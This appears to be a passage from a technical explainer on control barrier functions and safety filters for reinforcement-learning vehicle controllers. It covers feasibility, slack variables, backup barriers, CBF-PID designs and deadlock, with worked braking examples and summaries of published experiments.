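| 0.5 | 95.3 m | −5.3 m/s² |
| 1 | 65.3 m | −4.6 m/s² |
| 2 | 50.3 m | −3.2 m/s² |
| 5 | 41.3 m | +1.0 m/s² |

With γ = 1, a car that starts at 40 m begins by braking at 4.6 m/s². Over the next three seconds, the braking rises smoothly to about 5.7 m/s² and then eases as the agent keeps trying to drive forward and the car slowly approaches the 2 m clearance. The filter brakes more smoothly than the shield, but it also overrides the agent at distances where braking is not yet urgent.

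In continuous time, every value of γ in the table is safe, but a real filter computes a control and then holds it for a step. Suppose γ = 20 and the car has a margin of 1 m at 20 m/s. The condition then allows the car to keep its speed, and it travels 2 m in the next tenth of a second.

The *discrete-time* CBF condition avoids this problem by comparing the margin before and after the step:

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − λ)h(x_k), with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

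With λ = 0.1, the margin may fall from 4.67 m to no less than 4.2 m in one step, so the car must brake at about 4.58 m/s², almost the same as before. With λ = 1, the next margin only has to be non-negative. The disadvantage is that h(x_{k+1}) is usually not linear in the control. For the car it contains a term in a², so the problem is no longer exactly a quadratic program.

### When the control acts only indirectly

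One choice of h is the constraint itself, h = d − 2, which ignores stopping distance. Its derivative is ḣ = −v, which does not contain the acceleration, because the accelerator affects the gap only through the speed. The control first appears in the second derivative, so engineers say that this h has *relative degree* two.

A *high-order CBF* handles this with a chain of conditions. For the car, the chain is

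ψ₀ = d − 2,

ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + α₁(ψ₀) = −v + α₁(d − 2),

ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + α₂(ψ₁) ≥ 0.

The filter enforces the last line, which contains the acceleration. This keeps ψ₁ non-negative, which in turn keeps ψ₀ non-negative, provided both start non-negative.

The function α₁ is hard to choose. The simplest choice is α₁(ψ₀) = γ₁ψ₀, which makes ψ₁ ≥ 0 equivalent to d − 2 ≥ v/γ₁. This is a *headway* rule, which requires a gap proportional to speed rather than to its square. γ₁ must be at most 0.3 for the brakes to be sufficient at every speed up to 20 m/s. The rule would then require a gap of 68.7 m at 20 m/s, almost twice the 35.3 m that the car actually needs.

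Hailemichael, Ayalew and Ivanco (2024), in *Optimal control barrier functions for RL based safe powertrain control*, derive α₁ from the braking limit instead. For a stationary obstacle and the car's numbers, they use α₁(ψ₀) = √(12ψ₀), which makes ψ₁ ≥ 0 equivalent to v²/12 ≤ d − 2. The chain therefore gives Ω, the set introduced at the start of this section.

The filter is designed for a simulated truck weighing 5 to 12 tonnes, whose learning agent chooses the gear and the torque at the wheels. It uses two formulas so that the truck can approach faster when the gap is large. The second formula covers a truck that is too close to stop before the present position of the vehicle ahead, but is safe because that vehicle is still moving. The agent had no crashes in training or evaluation, and it earned more reward than with an earlier type of barrier filter. However, the calculation assumes that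 the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 2 m/s², a third of the braking limit of the car in this example.

### Candidate and valid barrier functions

Designers also use headway rules directly, for example

h = d − 1.5v,

which asks for a gap of at least 1.5 seconds. At 40 m and 20 m/s, h is 10, so the car seems to have plenty of room. The rate of change is ḣ = −v − 1.5a, and with γ = 1 the condition becomes −20 − 1.5a ≥ −10. The car would have to brake at 6.67 m/s², but its limit is 6. The quadratic program has no solution, although the car could still stop 6.7 m short of the obstacle.

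A function that is non-negative exactly on the desired set is a *candidate* CBF. It is *valid* if, at every state in that set, some permitted control meets the condition. The stopping-distance function is valid for this car, but the headway function is only a candidate. The theorem that the system never leaves the set applies only to valid CBFs. According to Xu and colleagues, no general method produces a valid CBF when the controls are limited, so engineers often use candidates without a guarantee.

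*On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes two causes of an unsolvable program. *Representational* infeasibility means the system could stay in the set, but the designer has picked an unsuitable h or α. In one example, doubling γ repairs the filter. *Intrinsic* infeasibility means no permitted control can keep the system in the set, so no choice of h or α for this set will help.

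The headway rule has the intrinsic kind. At the edge of its set, where h = 0, full braking gives ḣ = −v + 9, which is negative at any speed above 9 m/s. Even if the car brakes fully from a gap of 40 m at 20 m/s, h falls slightly below zero after 1.8 seconds, although the car is then in no danger of a collision. The set also contains states where even full braking cannot prevent a collision, such as a gap of 30 m at 20 m/s.

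Raising γ only delays the problem. With γ = 2, the condition requires no braking at 40 m and 20 m/s, but if the agent keeps proposing to accelerate, it requires braking at 6.9 m/s² four steps later. By then the car has 1.1 m of its stopping margin left instead of 4.7 m. In some systems, a larger γ doesn't even delay the problem. The 2026 paper *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* proves, for quadratic barriers and linear systems with unlimited controls, that if the program is unsolvable at some point in the set for one value of γ, it is unsolvable at some point for every value.

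Only the sign of h has a fixed meaning, so a larger h does not mean a safer car. In the example, the headway function gives 10 and the stopping-distance function gives 4.67 for the same state. Lin and colleagues prove that even among valid CBFs for the same set, a designer can set h to any positive value at any finite number of interior points. This freedom in choosing h is a problem for training methods that use its value as a reward.

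*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists two main open problems for filters of this kind. One is feasibility, and the other is deadlock, in which a vehicle stays safe but gets stuck.

### Slack variables

The quickest repair is to let the program violate the condition at a price. The designer adds a *slack variable* δ ≥ 0 and a penalty weight p:

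minimise (a − a_nom)² + pδ² subject to ḣ ≥ −γh − δ and a ∈ U.

This program always has a solution because δ can be as large as necessary. But the constraint is now soft, so the filter weighs safety against staying close to the agent's chosen action. With the headway function, the car brakes at only 3.7 m/s² when p = 1, but at the full 6 m/s² when p = 10. Unnecessary slack also weakens the filter. With the valid stopping-distance function and p = 1, the car brakes at 4.0 m/s² instead of 4.6. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that most methods of this type lack safety guarantees.

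*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes slack in both of its CBF conditions for motorway driving. A small language model trained with reinforcement learning decides whether to keep the lane or change to the left or right. A planner then computes acceleration and steering by *model predictive control* (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of future controls and applies only the first. The planner looks ahead ten steps of 0.2 seconds and imposes the two conditions in discrete time over those steps. The first condition's barrier is a headway function, which equals the distance to the vehicle ahead minus a multiple of the speed minus a fixed safety distance. The second condition's barrier keeps a sideways distance from vehicles in the next lane.

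Shu and colleagues simulated 100 one-minute drives in three-lane traffic at each of three densities. A drive failed if the car crashed or the planner found no solution.

| System | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL, with slack | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| SO-DM, without slack | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| DRB-FSM, without slack | 29% | 10% | 2% |

The paper attributes the two older systems' poor results mainly to their lack of slack, though they also make lane-change decisions differently. A more controlled test varied only the penalty on slack, in heavier traffic on four and five lanes. Lowering the penalty reduced the success rates from 97.5% to 90%, from 92.5% to 87.5%, and from 80% to 77.5%.

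Slack is useful in practice because a planner that slightly violates a distance rule is better than one that returns no answer. But the paper has "safety guarantees" in its title, and 16 of 100 drives in dense traffic failed. A filter with recursive feasibility would rule out both kinds of failure within its model.

### Barriers from a backup manoeuvre

Another repair is to construct a smaller set in which the vehicle can certainly stay. *Backup CBFs* do this by simulating a backup policy, as model predictive shielding does. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) uses the term *backup set* for the terminal set in which the backup policy keeps the system, and S_I for the larger set of states from which the policy can safely reach the backup set within a time T.

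For the car, S_I is the set Ω if T is long enough for full braking to stop the car. The simulation finds the stopping distance, so the designer does not need to know the formula v²/12, which is useful for systems that have no such formula. Gacsi and colleagues use the method for a vehicle that brakes with its left and right wheels on surfaces of different grip, where the filter has to prevent a spin while keeping the stopping distance short.

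At each moment, the filter simulates the backup from the current state and calculates how the current control would shift every point of the simulated path. It then imposes a CBF condition at each of these points. For the car at 40 m and 20 m/s with γ = 1, the condition at the end of the braking manoeuvre again gives a ≤ −4.6. The conditions at earlier points can be stricter. For example, 2.5 seconds into the manoeuvre, the simulated car is moving at 5 m/s with 6.75 m to spare, and the condition requires braking at 5.3 m/s².

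At a gap of 35.3 m, which leaves no margin, the same point would require braking at 7.2 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. The theorem that Gacsi and colleagues cite establishes only that some suitable function α exists, and γh with γ = 1 is not suitable here. Computers also check the conditions at only a limited number of points along the path, which can weaken the guarantee.

The choice of backup also limits what the vehicle may do. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) notes that a small backup set or an overly cautious backup policy makes the filter conservative, and proposes a way to compute larger sets. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes a common starting point, a region around a resting state where a simple feedback controller can hold the system. According to Gacsi and colleagues, many earlier designs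 were based on physical intuition, without always verifying that the backup policy keeps the system in the backup set.

### The backup-horizon barrier

Xu and colleagues simplify this construction for connected vehicles with their *backup-horizon CBF*. Their backup policy brakes each vehicle as hard as possible while steering it back towards the centre of its route. Because braking always ends in a standstill, the method requires neither a fixed time T nor a specially designed backup set. The simulation runs until every vehicle has stopped, which takes at most 36 steps of 0.1 seconds for a car at 20 m/s.

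The filter repeats the following procedure at each step:

1. Simulate the backup policy from the current state until all vehicles stand still.
2. For each constraint, such as the distance between two vehicles, record the smallest margin along the way. This is the *backup value* B.
3. Find the control closest to the nominal one for which the backup value after the next step is at least (1 − λ)B.

This is a discrete-time CBF condition with B in the role of h. It is recursively feasible because, if the vehicles brake now, the next simulation is the remainder of the present one, so its smallest margin cannot be lower than B. Braking therefore meets the condition for every constraint at once, and no two constraints can conflict. For the car with the simplified motion used here, B equals the stopping-distance function, which is 4.67 m. The filter requires braking at 4.58 m/s² with λ = 0.1 but allows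 acceleration of about 1 m/s² with λ = 0.5.

The condition depends nonlinearly on the control, so the filter cannot solve the problem exactly with a quadratic program. It instead solves a linear approximation, with slack variables to ensure a solution exists, and checks the resulting control against the exact condition, without slack. If the control fails, the filter refines the approximation and tries again up to three times before using the backup. Slack can make the proposed control worse, but the exact check prevents it from letting an unsafe control through.

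With several vehicles, each has to choose its control without knowing what the others will choose at the same moment. In Xu and colleagues' method, every vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step, so both vehicles in a pair can compute the same two braking paths. The distance between these paths, minus the required clearance, is a budget that the two vehicles share. If this budget is 5 m at the closest point and λ is 0.5, the two vehicles together may use up 2.5 m there. The vehicle approaching the other receives the larger share, for example 2 m, and the other receives 0.5 m. Both measure their shares along the same fixed direction, because otherwise two deviations that are each acceptable could add up to a collision when the vehicles turn.

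The guarantee holds only if the vehicles move as the model predicts, start in a state from which braking still works, all cooperate, and receive each other's messages without delay. The proof covers only the sampling instants, ten times a second, and not the motion in between. Within these limits the barrier is valid by construction, unlike the one-step barriers that Xu and colleagues compared it with.

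### Discs, ellipses and rectangles

In more than one dimension, h also depends on how the designer represents a vehicle's shape. Discs are popular because the distance between two discs is just the distance between their centres minus their radii. But a disc that covers a whole car is far wider than the car. The table compares several shapes that cover a car 4.6 m long and 2.0 m wide. The last column shows the sideways room left when the car drives straight along a lane 3 m wide.

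| Shape | Length | Width | Room left in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disc | 5.0 m | 5.0 m | none |
| Smallest ellipse | 6.5 m | 2.8 m | 0.2 m |
| Three discs in a row | 5.6 m | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Capsule (a rectangle with semicircular ends) | 6.6 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Exact rectangle | 4.6 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |

All of these shapes are safe, since they cover the whole car, but the larger ones make the filter flag collisions that would not happen. With one disc per car, two cars could not pass each other in neighbouring lanes. Xu and colleagues note that such approximations can reduce traffic flow or even cause deadlocks. Using more discs fits the car's shape more closely, but each one adds constraints. With n discs in a row, the radius is √((ℓ/2n)² + (w/2)²) for a vehicle of length ℓ and width w, so each of five discs would still be 2.2 m wide.

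The exact distance between two rectangles is harder to use because it has kinks, for example where the nearest part of a car changes from a side to a corner. At a kink, the gradient ∇h in the continuous-time condition does not exist. Some filters smooth the distance or replace it with a simpler lower bound. One such bound measures the gap only along directions parallel to the rectangles' sides. For two parallel cars whose nearest corners are 1 m apart both lengthwise and sideways, it gives 1 m instead of the true 1.41 m. The backup-horizon CBF can use the exact distance because it compares margins at predicted positions and needs no gradient.

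### A filter for road boundaries

Xu, Che and Alrifaee handled the kinks differently in their filter, which keeps a single vehicle on the road. Digital maps usually describe a road edge as a chain of straight segments, and the distance to such a chain has a kink near every joint. Their filter uses a *pseudo-distance*, which blends the directions of neighbouring segments so that the gradient changes smoothly. Three discs cover the vehicle, and each must keep clear of the left and right edges, which makes six constraints.

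Acceleration and steering rate affect the position only indirectly, so the barrier has relative degree two. Instead of a high-order chain with two functions α₁ and α₂, the filter predicts the change in h over one time step from its first two derivatives and needs only one α:

Δt·ḣ + ½Δt²·ḧ + α(h) ≥ 0.

The researchers deliberately undertrained the policy to make the test demanding. It drove on four maps: a laboratory track, a motorway interchange, an urban intersection and an artificial intersection with curved lanes. On each map they ran five 30-second simulations and put the vehicle back on the road after every collision.

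| Map | Average collisions without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory track | 28.6 | 0 |
| Motorway interchange | 26.2 | 0 |
| Urban intersection | 11.0 | 0 |
| Artificial intersection | 7.0 | 0 |

The filter needed less than 25 milliseconds per step, fast enough to run 40 times a second. The result shows that a barrier filter can keep a vehicle on roads with complicated shapes even when the policy driving it is very poor.

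However, the test covered only ten minutes of driving with the filter, with no other traffic. The control limits were also extremely loose. The simulated vehicle was a model car 16 cm long that could accelerate or brake at 40 m/s², or 250 times its length per second squared. For the full-size car with a braking limit of 6 m/s², the figure is 1.3. With such strong brakes, a filter that looks only one step ahead rarely fails to find a safe action. Xu, Che and Alrifaee warn that a sudden narrowing of the road could make the program unsolvable, especially with tight control limits.

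### Learned barriers

For complicated robots, there may be no obvious formula for h. Guerrier and colleagues explain that designing one takes a lot of expert knowledge, and that the designer usually doesn't know how large the safe set could be. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to represent h. A typical method labels sample states as safe or unsafe, then penalises the network when h has the wrong sign at a sample or when the CBF condition fails there. This tests h only at the samples, but a valid CBF has to meet the condition at every state in the set.

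In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) found that learned barriers often fail to be valid, especially when the controls are limited. They propose learning h from *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which gives the smallest future margin under the best possible control. For the car approaching an obstacle, this margin is again d − 2 − v²/12. In general, it is the solution of a differential equation. As with safety shields, solving on a grid becomes impractical beyond a few dimensions, so they train a network to satisfy the equation approximately. The network also takes γ as an input, so an engineer can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining the network.

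Tests of the method used three simulated vehicles that move at constant speed and can only steer, with nine state variables in total. An established type of learned barrier wrongly classified the starting state as safe in 28% to 31% of the runs, depending on γ. The new network did so in 0.8% to 2.2%.

To correct the remaining errors, they simulated three million starting states and compared the network's predictions with the outcomes. They calculated a safety margin from the differences and subtracted it from h. This procedure is called *conformal prediction*. After the correction, no run started from a state that the network had wrongly classified as safe, but the network wrongly rejected 7% to 16% of the starting states as unsafe.

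The corrected barrier still has a weaker guarantee than a valid CBF. The guarantee is statistical, with a confidence level between 98.5% and 99.5%, and it covers only a limited time and starting states like those in the sample. The calibration runs used the network's own safe policy, whereas in operation a different policy would drive the vehicles and the filter would correct its actions.

A computer can in principle prove that a network meets the CBF condition everywhere. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most methods for doing this need complete knowledge of the system and rely on logical solvers whose computing time grows exponentially for deep networks. Learned barriers can coordinate more than a thousand simulated agents, but Xu and colleagues note that nobody has verified these barriers. For a car that can brake to a stop, a barrier built from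 the braking manoeuvre is safer because its validity follows from the model, not from training data. Learned barriers are more useful for systems with no known manoeuvre of this kind.

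## Building a CBF-PID controller

Many learning agents for traffic choose a manoeuvre, such as "change to the left lane", instead of an acceleration. The PID part of a CBF-PID controller then works out the throttle, brake and steering. Some researchers use the barrier function to decide which manoeuvres the agent may choose, and others use it to correct the command that the PID controller sends to the vehicle. Only the second method guarantees that the command meets the barrier condition.

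### The three terms

A PID controller works from the *error* e, the difference between a target and the measured value. For a car with a target speed, e = v_target − v, and the controller commands the acceleration

a_PID = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·(de/dt).

The constants K_p, K_i and K_d are the *gains*, which an engineer tunes. Suppose the target is 25 m/s, K_p is 0.5 per second, K_i is 0.1 per second squared, and K_d is zero.

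The *proportional* term reacts to the present error. At 20 m/s the error is 5 m/s, so this term contributes 2.5 m/s². It shrinks as the car approaches the target. On a hill that slows the car by 0.5 m/s², the proportional term alone holds the car at 24 m/s, where the term balances the slope. The *integral* term adds up the error over time and keeps growing until the error is gone. Once the sum reaches 5 m, this term supplies the missing 0.5 m/s² and the car can hold 25 m/s. The *derivative* term reacts to how fast the error changes. When the car approaches its target quickly, this term reduces the acceleration early, which limits overshoot.

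The formula does not include the gap to the obstacle, so at 40 m from a stopped vehicle the proportional term contributes the same 2.5 m/s² as on an empty road. An engineer could have the controller target a gap of 2 m instead, but overshooting that target by 2 m would mean hitting the obstacle. MathWorks notes in *Safe PID Controller for Two Link Robot using High-Order Control Barrier Function* that a standard PID controller has no way to enforce safety constraints.

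*Safe CAV lane changes using MARL and control barrier functions* (Hegde and Bouroche, 2024) uses PID to carry out an agent's manoeuvres because it is simple enough to run in real time and, unlike model predictive control, needs no model of the vehicle. Training a single network to go from observation to steering would take a great deal of data. However, adding a barrier function gives up part of PID's advantage over model predictive control, because the barrier function also needs a vehicle model.

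### Screening the manoeuvres

*Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses the barrier function to screen manoeuvres. Each vehicle has seven manoeuvres: keep the present speed, change left, change right, brake, and three ranges of throttle. Vehicles within 100 m of each other share their observations by radio.

The barrier function compares the gap to the vehicle ahead with a safe following distance:

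D_f = c₁v + c₂(v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)) + D.

Here v and b are the car's own speed and braking limit, and v_f and b_f are those of the vehicle ahead. The first term is the distance the car travels before it reacts. The second is the difference between the two braking distances, and D is a fixed buffer. The barrier function is the gap minus D_f. For a vehicle behind, the two vehicles swap roles in the formula, because the follower needs room to brake.

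With c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1, D = 2 m and a stationary obstacle, this is the stopping-distance function d − 2 − v²/12 from the previous section. If c₁ is 0.5 seconds instead, a car at 20 m/s has to stay at least 45.3 m from a stopped vehicle, but only 12 m from a vehicle ahead that has the same speed and brakes.

At each decision, the safety check goes through every manoeuvre:

1. It identifies the vehicles that matter. For staying in the lane, these are the ones directly ahead and behind. For a lane change, they include those ahead and behind in the target lane.
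2. A nominal controller, such as a PID controller, computes the control for the manoeuvre.
3. The check sets up a CBF-QP with this control as the nominal one and a barrier condition for each relevant vehicle.
4. If the program has a solution, the manoeuvre goes on the list of safe ones.

The agent then chooses from the list, so this is a form of masking. If the list is empty, the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

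Zhang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a hazard vehicle. At the intersection, the hazard vehicle ran a red light while three connected vehicles were crossing. On the motorway, it braked hard in front of three connected vehicles. A harder motorway test had ten vehicles in dense traffic, five of them connected. The table shows the share of runs without a collision.

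| Test | Without the shield | With the shield | With the shield but no radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 20% | 94% | 44% |
| Motorway | 2% | 90% | not tested |
| Hard motorway | 0% | 78% | 48% |

The shielded vehicles also earned more reward, which depended on speed. They had no collisions at the intersection or on the motorway when there was no hazard vehicle.

The shield made a large difference, but the unshielded agents had also trained without it, so the comparison does not isolate its effect at test time. The results without radio show how much the shield depends on information, because vehicles at the intersection then learned of the red-light runner only when it came into view, and those on the hard motorway didn't know when another connected vehicle intended to change lanes. Even with radio, the shielded vehicles crashed in 6% to 22% of runs, so the method did not provide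 the safety guarantee that a valid barrier function offers in theory.

### What the feasibility test ignores

One possible reason is that the safety check does not test the PID command, u_PID. This command appears only in the program's objective, ½‖u − u_PID‖², so whether a solution exists depends only on the barrier conditions and any control bounds. The check therefore shows that *some* control would be safe, but that control may be very different from the one the PID controller is about to apply.

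For the earlier example of a car at 40 m and 20 m/s, the barrier condition with γ = 1 requires braking at 4.6 m/s² or more. If the agent considers full throttle, the nominal command is +3 m/s², but the program still has a solution, −4.6 m/s², so full throttle goes on the list of safe manoeuvres. Full braking passes for the same reason. The five manoeuvres that stay in the lane involve the same vehicles, so they have the same barrier conditions. Unless their control bounds differ, they all pass or all fail, and the check can distinguish only between staying in the lane, moving left and moving right.

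This does no harm if the vehicle then applies the program's solution. But Zhang and colleagues describe the agent sending its chosen manoeuvre to the controller, which computes a throttle value within the chosen range, and they don't mention applying the program's solution. If the example car accelerates at 3 m/s² for half a second before the next decision, it will be travelling at 21.5 m/s, 29.6 m from the obstacle, and will need 38.5 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s.

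The program as printed also has no control bounds, although the definition of the barrier function in the same paper does. Without bounds, the check can approve a state in which the car can no longer stop in time. At 30 m and 20 m/s, for example, the program's solution is to brake at 7.6 m/s², but the car's limit is 6 m/s². The simulation code may well contain the bounds, but the published guarantee depends on them too.

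The check can still reject dangerous lane changes, because the conditions for two vehicles can contradict each other. Suppose the car is about to move into a space with 8 m to the vehicle ahead and 8 m to the one behind, with all three travelling at 20 m/s. With c₁ = 0.5 seconds and the other values as before, the condition for the vehicle ahead requires braking at 1.0 m/s² or more, while the condition for the vehicle behind requires accelerating at 1.2 m/s² or more. No control input can satisfy both, so the check rejects the lane change. This and the emergency stop probably account for part of the improvement in the tests.

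A simple fix is to check the PID command itself against the barrier condition and reject the manoeuvre if the condition fails. A less strict version would allow small corrections, as long as the vehicle applies them. In the example, the program would have to change full throttle by 7.6 m/s² but would leave full braking unchanged, so either version would reject full throttle and accept full braking.

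### What the vehicle actually executes

The 2023 paper on hierarchical control by Zhang and colleagues, which compared a CBF-PID design with model predictive control, uses the label "CBF-PID controller" for three earlier projects. One is the 2022 shield, and the other two describe more clearly what reaches the vehicle.

*Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Miao, 2020) introduced one such controller. The agent decides twice a second whether to keep its lane or change to the left or right. A CBF-QP then controls the vehicle 100 times a second, so it can correct the control 50 times between decisions. The vehicle executes the QP's solution, so the applied control is the same as the approved one. The label "CBF-PID" is loose because the nominal control comes from a formula for following a planned path, not from a PID controller.

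If the program has no solution for the agent's choice, the controller tries the other manoeuvres in order of the total reward the agent expects from each. If none works, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. Unlike the 2022 shield, this controller lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only when necessary.

Han and Miao's final program includes a slack variable ζ. With unlimited slack, it could never reject a manoeuvre. Their theorem therefore assumes that ζ stays below some limit Z. It then guarantees only that

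h ≥ −Z/η,

where η is the share of the margin that the vehicle may use up in one step. If Z is 0.1 m and η is 0.1, a required clearance of 2 m may shrink to 1 m. That may be acceptable, but the designer has to include it in the clearance. The theorem also covers disturbances, as long as they stay within a known bound.

In simulated motorway traffic, the controller changed 4,416 actions per episode at the lowest traffic density and 242,976 at the highest. If every vehicle made one decision in each of the 2,000 steps, these are about 2% and 13% of all decisions. Han and Miao present these figures as collisions avoided, which overstates the effect because not every rejected manoeuvre would have ended in a crash. Vehicles with the controller completed every episode safely, while those without it usually crashed within the first few steps.

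Han, Zhou and colleagues describe a later version for several learning agents in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Safe and Efficient Behavior Planning*. It maps unsafe actions to safe ones during training and execution. Hegde and Bouroche (2025) write in *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* that its drawback is the computing time it can take to calculate a reference path for every possible manoeuvre.

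The other project, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Guided by Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), translates safety rules written in temporal logic into barrier functions. In its main example, broken-down vehicles block three lanes, and the agents have to pass one after another through the only open lane. The shield converts each manoeuvre into a control, then solves a CBF-QP "to return a safe control input". It also filters out unsafe manoeuvres, so it combines screening with correction.

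The formula for their program appears to contain an error. Its constraint requires only that the best available control meet the barrier condition, not that the chosen control meet it. As written, the program would return the agent's control unchanged whenever any safe control exists. This contradicts the accompanying text, so a programmer should apply the condition to the chosen control, as the text describes.

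Wang and colleagues also use a different following distance, (1 + ε)v + (v − v_f)²/(2b), where ε is a small constant. The second term is the distance the car needs to slow to the speed of the vehicle ahead, if that vehicle holds its speed. If both can brake at 6 m/s² and the car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a vehicle at 20 m/s, the formula with ε = 0 requires 38.3 m. But if the vehicle ahead brakes fully, the car needs 41.7 m even if it reacts instantly.

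### Correcting the command

The more direct design leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the agent and places the barrier function after the PID controller. Hegde and Bouroche describe it most clearly in their 2024 paper. The vehicle executes

u = u_PID + u_CBF,

where u_CBF is the smallest correction for which the sum meets the barrier conditions. This is the CBF-QP from the previous section with the PID command as the nominal action. For the car at 40 m and 20 m/s, the PID controller commands 2.5 m/s², the correction is −7.1, and the car brakes at 4.6 m/s². Whatever the agent chooses, the applied control meets the barrier condition as long as the program has a solution.

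The arrangement does not require a learning agent. MathWorks's 2026 software includes an example in which two PID controllers, one for each joint, move the tip of a robot arm to a target while a high-order barrier function keeps the tip above a horizontal line. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) applies a similar filter to an existing flight controller. Its safety proof assumes that the quadratic program remains solvable throughout the flight.

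For lane changes, Hegde and Bouroche's 2024 design uses a barrier that combines the lengthwise gap Δx with the sideways gap Δy:

h = Δx/x_safe + Δy/y_safe − 1.

Two cars side by side must keep the full sideways distance y_safe. As one moves closer sideways, the lengthwise gap between them must grow. With a safe headway of 0.5 seconds, x_safe is 10 m at 20 m/s. If y_safe is 1 m and the sideways gap is 0.5 m, the cars must be at least 5 m apart lengthwise.

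Each vehicle's program needs the decisions of the vehicles ahead as input, so the vehicles decide one after another, starting with the one in front. This avoids planning for the worst possible behaviour of every other vehicle, but it requires perfect radio contact, and the ordering works only on roads with two lanes. The paper presents the design without experiments.

The 2025 version, called the Hybrid Safety Shield, drops the ordering and has each vehicle assume the worst about the others. It uses optimisation for speed and simple rules for lane changes:

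1. Five times a second, the agent chooses to change lanes, follow the lane, speed up or slow down.
2. Fifteen times a second, a feedback controller proposes an acceleration and a steering angle. The shield converts the acceleration into the speed that the car would have after the next step.
3. A quadratic program finds the smallest correction to this speed that keeps a headway of 0.5 seconds, plus a small buffer, to the vehicle ahead. The shield converts the result back into an acceleration.
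4. If a lane change would bring the car too close to a vehicle in the target lane, the shield steers it back to the centre of its present lane. It can do so even in the middle of the manoeuvre.

Hegde and Bouroche tested the shield on a simulated motorway entrance, running 100 episodes at each of two traffic levels, with up to eight vehicles.

| Traffic | Crashes with the shield | Crashes without it | Speed with the shield | Speed without it |
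|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 6.3 | 28.4 m/s | 27.7 m/s |
| Moderate | 0 | 5 | 26.5 m/s | 27.3 m/s |

The crash counts are averages. The shield prevented all crashes with almost no loss of speed, and the headway never fell below 0.5 seconds during the evaluations in moderate traffic.

The conditions were favourable, however, because all vehicles were connected, shared their states without delay or loss, and started 50 m apart. Hegde and Bouroche left out denser traffic because it might not offer enough opportunities for safe lane changes. Their program contains a slack variable, so it returns an answer even when no permitted control keeps the headway. This can happen when a car closes in on a much slower one. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s, would have to brake at 20 m/s² to keep a headway of 0.5 seconds. The shield is therefore reliable only if it starts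 slowing the car early enough.

### Safe but stuck

A filter of this kind can also stop a vehicle permanently. A stationary vehicle in front of a stationary obstacle always meets the barrier condition, since h is not decreasing. Engineers observed this problem on a one-tenth-scale car in which a CBF-QP corrected the output of a PID controller. The car stayed safe but reached *sticking points*, where it met the barrier condition but no longer moved towards its goal.

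The cause is easiest to see with a small robot that can move in any direction. Its goal is 10 m to the east, and halfway there is a round obstacle with a radius of 2 m, including the required clearance. The nominal controller commands a velocity straight towards the goal. When the robot reaches the western edge of the obstacle, this command points at the obstacle's centre. The quadratic program removes the part of the command that leads into the obstacle, which here is the whole command, so the robot stops even though it could drive around.

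In general, a robot of this type gets stuck where the nominal command points directly against the gradient ∇h, the direction in which safety increases fastest. If the robot in the example is slightly off the centre line, the filter leaves a small sideways component of the command, which carries the robot further from the line and eventually around the obstacle. The sticking point is unstable, so a small disturbance frees the robot.

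A long flat wall is worse because the robot always returns to the sticking point opposite the goal and stays there. If the robot is 10 cm north of that point, the remaining component of the command points south, and the same happens in reverse on the other side. *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (2024) confirms that filters can create both stable and unstable resting points of this kind, even if the nominal controller alone would always reach the goal.

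A car has a further problem, because it cannot move sideways. In a simple model called the *unicycle*, the controls are the forward speed and the turning rate. If h is the distance to an obstacle, its rate of change depends on the speed and current heading, but not on the turning rate. The filter can therefore slow the car down but leaves the steering unchanged, while the PID controller keeps steering towards the goal and therefore towards the obstacle. The car can get stuck even well off the centre line, where the robot that moves in any direction would slide past.

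An agent that chooses manoeuvres may be able to free the car by choosing a lane change, if the safety check allows one. But if the agent keeps choosing the same manoeuvre, the filter will keep the car stopped.

### Adding a control Lyapunov function

A common remedy is to replace the PID controller with a second condition in the quadratic program, one that requires progress. A *control Lyapunov function* (CLF) is a function V of the state that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and that some control can always reduce. For the robot, V can be the squared distance to the goal. The combined program is

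minimise ‖u‖² + pδ² subject to V̇ ≤ −cV + δ and ḣ ≥ −γh.

The constant c sets how fast V should fall. The slack δ applies only to the progress condition, so the program can relax that condition, but not the safety condition, when the two conflict.

This alone does not solve the problem. At the western edge of the round obstacle, the robot could reduce V only by moving east, which the barrier condition forbids. A step to the side leaves V unchanged at first, so it does not improve the program's objective. The optimal solution is to stand still and accept the slack.

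Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, prove that these programs can create unwanted resting points that attract the system from nearby states, even with linear dynamics and a single convex obstacle. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives conditions for such points that apply both to programs that combine control and safety, like these, and to filters behind a separate controller. The conditions also cover cases where several obstacles overlap.

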